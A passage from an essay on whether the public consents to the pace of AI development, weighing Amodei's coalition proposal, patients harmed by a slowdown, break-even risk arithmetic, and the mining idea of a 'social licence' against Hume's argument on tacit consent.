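The 2024 essay also proposes putting pressure on whole countries. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI and then offer AI's benefits to other countries in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy. He doesn't say whether the benefits include medicines. If they do, a government that refused the offer would be refusing cures on behalf of its sick citizens. The Belmont commission's examples of undue influence include threatening to withdraw health care to which a person is otherwise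 entitled. Amodei could reply that an offer isn't a threat, since nobody is entitled to another country's inventions. But he also writes of the dignity and equality "that we owe to every human being", and it is hard to justify making something owed to everyone conditional on their government's support.

### Patients who can't wait

People who are ill have the strongest objection to a slowdown, but nobody asks them whether they consent to one. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early cancer that doctors couldn't have treated 50 years ago.

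Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If AI eventually prevented 95 percent of these deaths, which Amodei thinks possible, delaying AI progress by a year would result in about 9.5 million more deaths. But AI built in a hurry could cause a catastrophe. In a world of 8.2 billion people, a year's delay would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it made a catastrophe that killed everyone about 0.12 percentage points less likely. Even if AI could prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, the break-even reduction would be about 0.7 points. The delay is therefore worth accepting for anyone who thinks the danger is real and that a year of safety research would reduce it substantially, but not for anyone who thinks the danger is negligible.

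This calculation can justify a policy, but it doesn't mean that the people harmed by the policy consented to it. A patient who dies during the delay didn't agree to wait, and a person who dies in an AI disaster wouldn't have agreed to such fast development. Either course imposes risks on people who haven't consented, so those who choose it owe them reasons and a way to object.

They can also try to reduce the conflict. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to research on making AI more capable, so a hospital or cancer laboratory could presumably use a new model during the wait. Such a slowdown would harm today's patients much less than stopping all use, although they would still wait longer for the next model.

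### A "license to operate"

In a clip that circulated on 10 November 2026, Amodei said that the company that gets the risks right will have "the license to operate", because society will trust it to build the benefits in the right way. Reece (2026) transcribed the clip in *Disease relics* and found it the most compelling justification he had seen for Anthropic's approach. But he doubted it would work, since too much talk of doom could make people distrust every AI company.

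The term "social licence" comes from mining. In the 1990s, mining companies found that a legal permit was not enough if people near a mine opposed it, and they used the term for the approval that local people give informally. Good conduct by an AI company deserves trust in the same way, but trust isn't consent, and neither are two other things that companies sometimes offer instead of consent.

| | What it shows | What may be missing |
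|---|---|---|
| Trust | People expect the company to behave well | Knowledge of what it is going to do |
| Market uptake | Customers would rather have the product than go without | The agreement of everyone else it affects |
| Later approval | People are content with how things turned out | Any chance to refuse beforehand |

Altman relies mostly on the last of these. He writes that "people are capable of adapting to almost anything", and that living through the changes will probably feel impressive but manageable. He is probably right that people will adapt, but they also adapt to prison and war, so adapting to something doesn't show that they chose it.

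David Hume made a similar point in 1748 against philosophers who held that people consent to their government simply by staying in the country. By that reasoning, he argued, a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by remaining on board, even though he can leave only by jumping into the sea. People who dislike the pace of AI are in a milder version of that man's position. They can cancel a subscription, but their employer, bank and country's army may keep using the same model.

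People who live near a mine can at least block the road to it. This is a crude way to withdraw the licence, but the company knows they can do it. Amodei's version would need an equivalent, such as a law that lets an elected body stop a company that has lost the public's trust.
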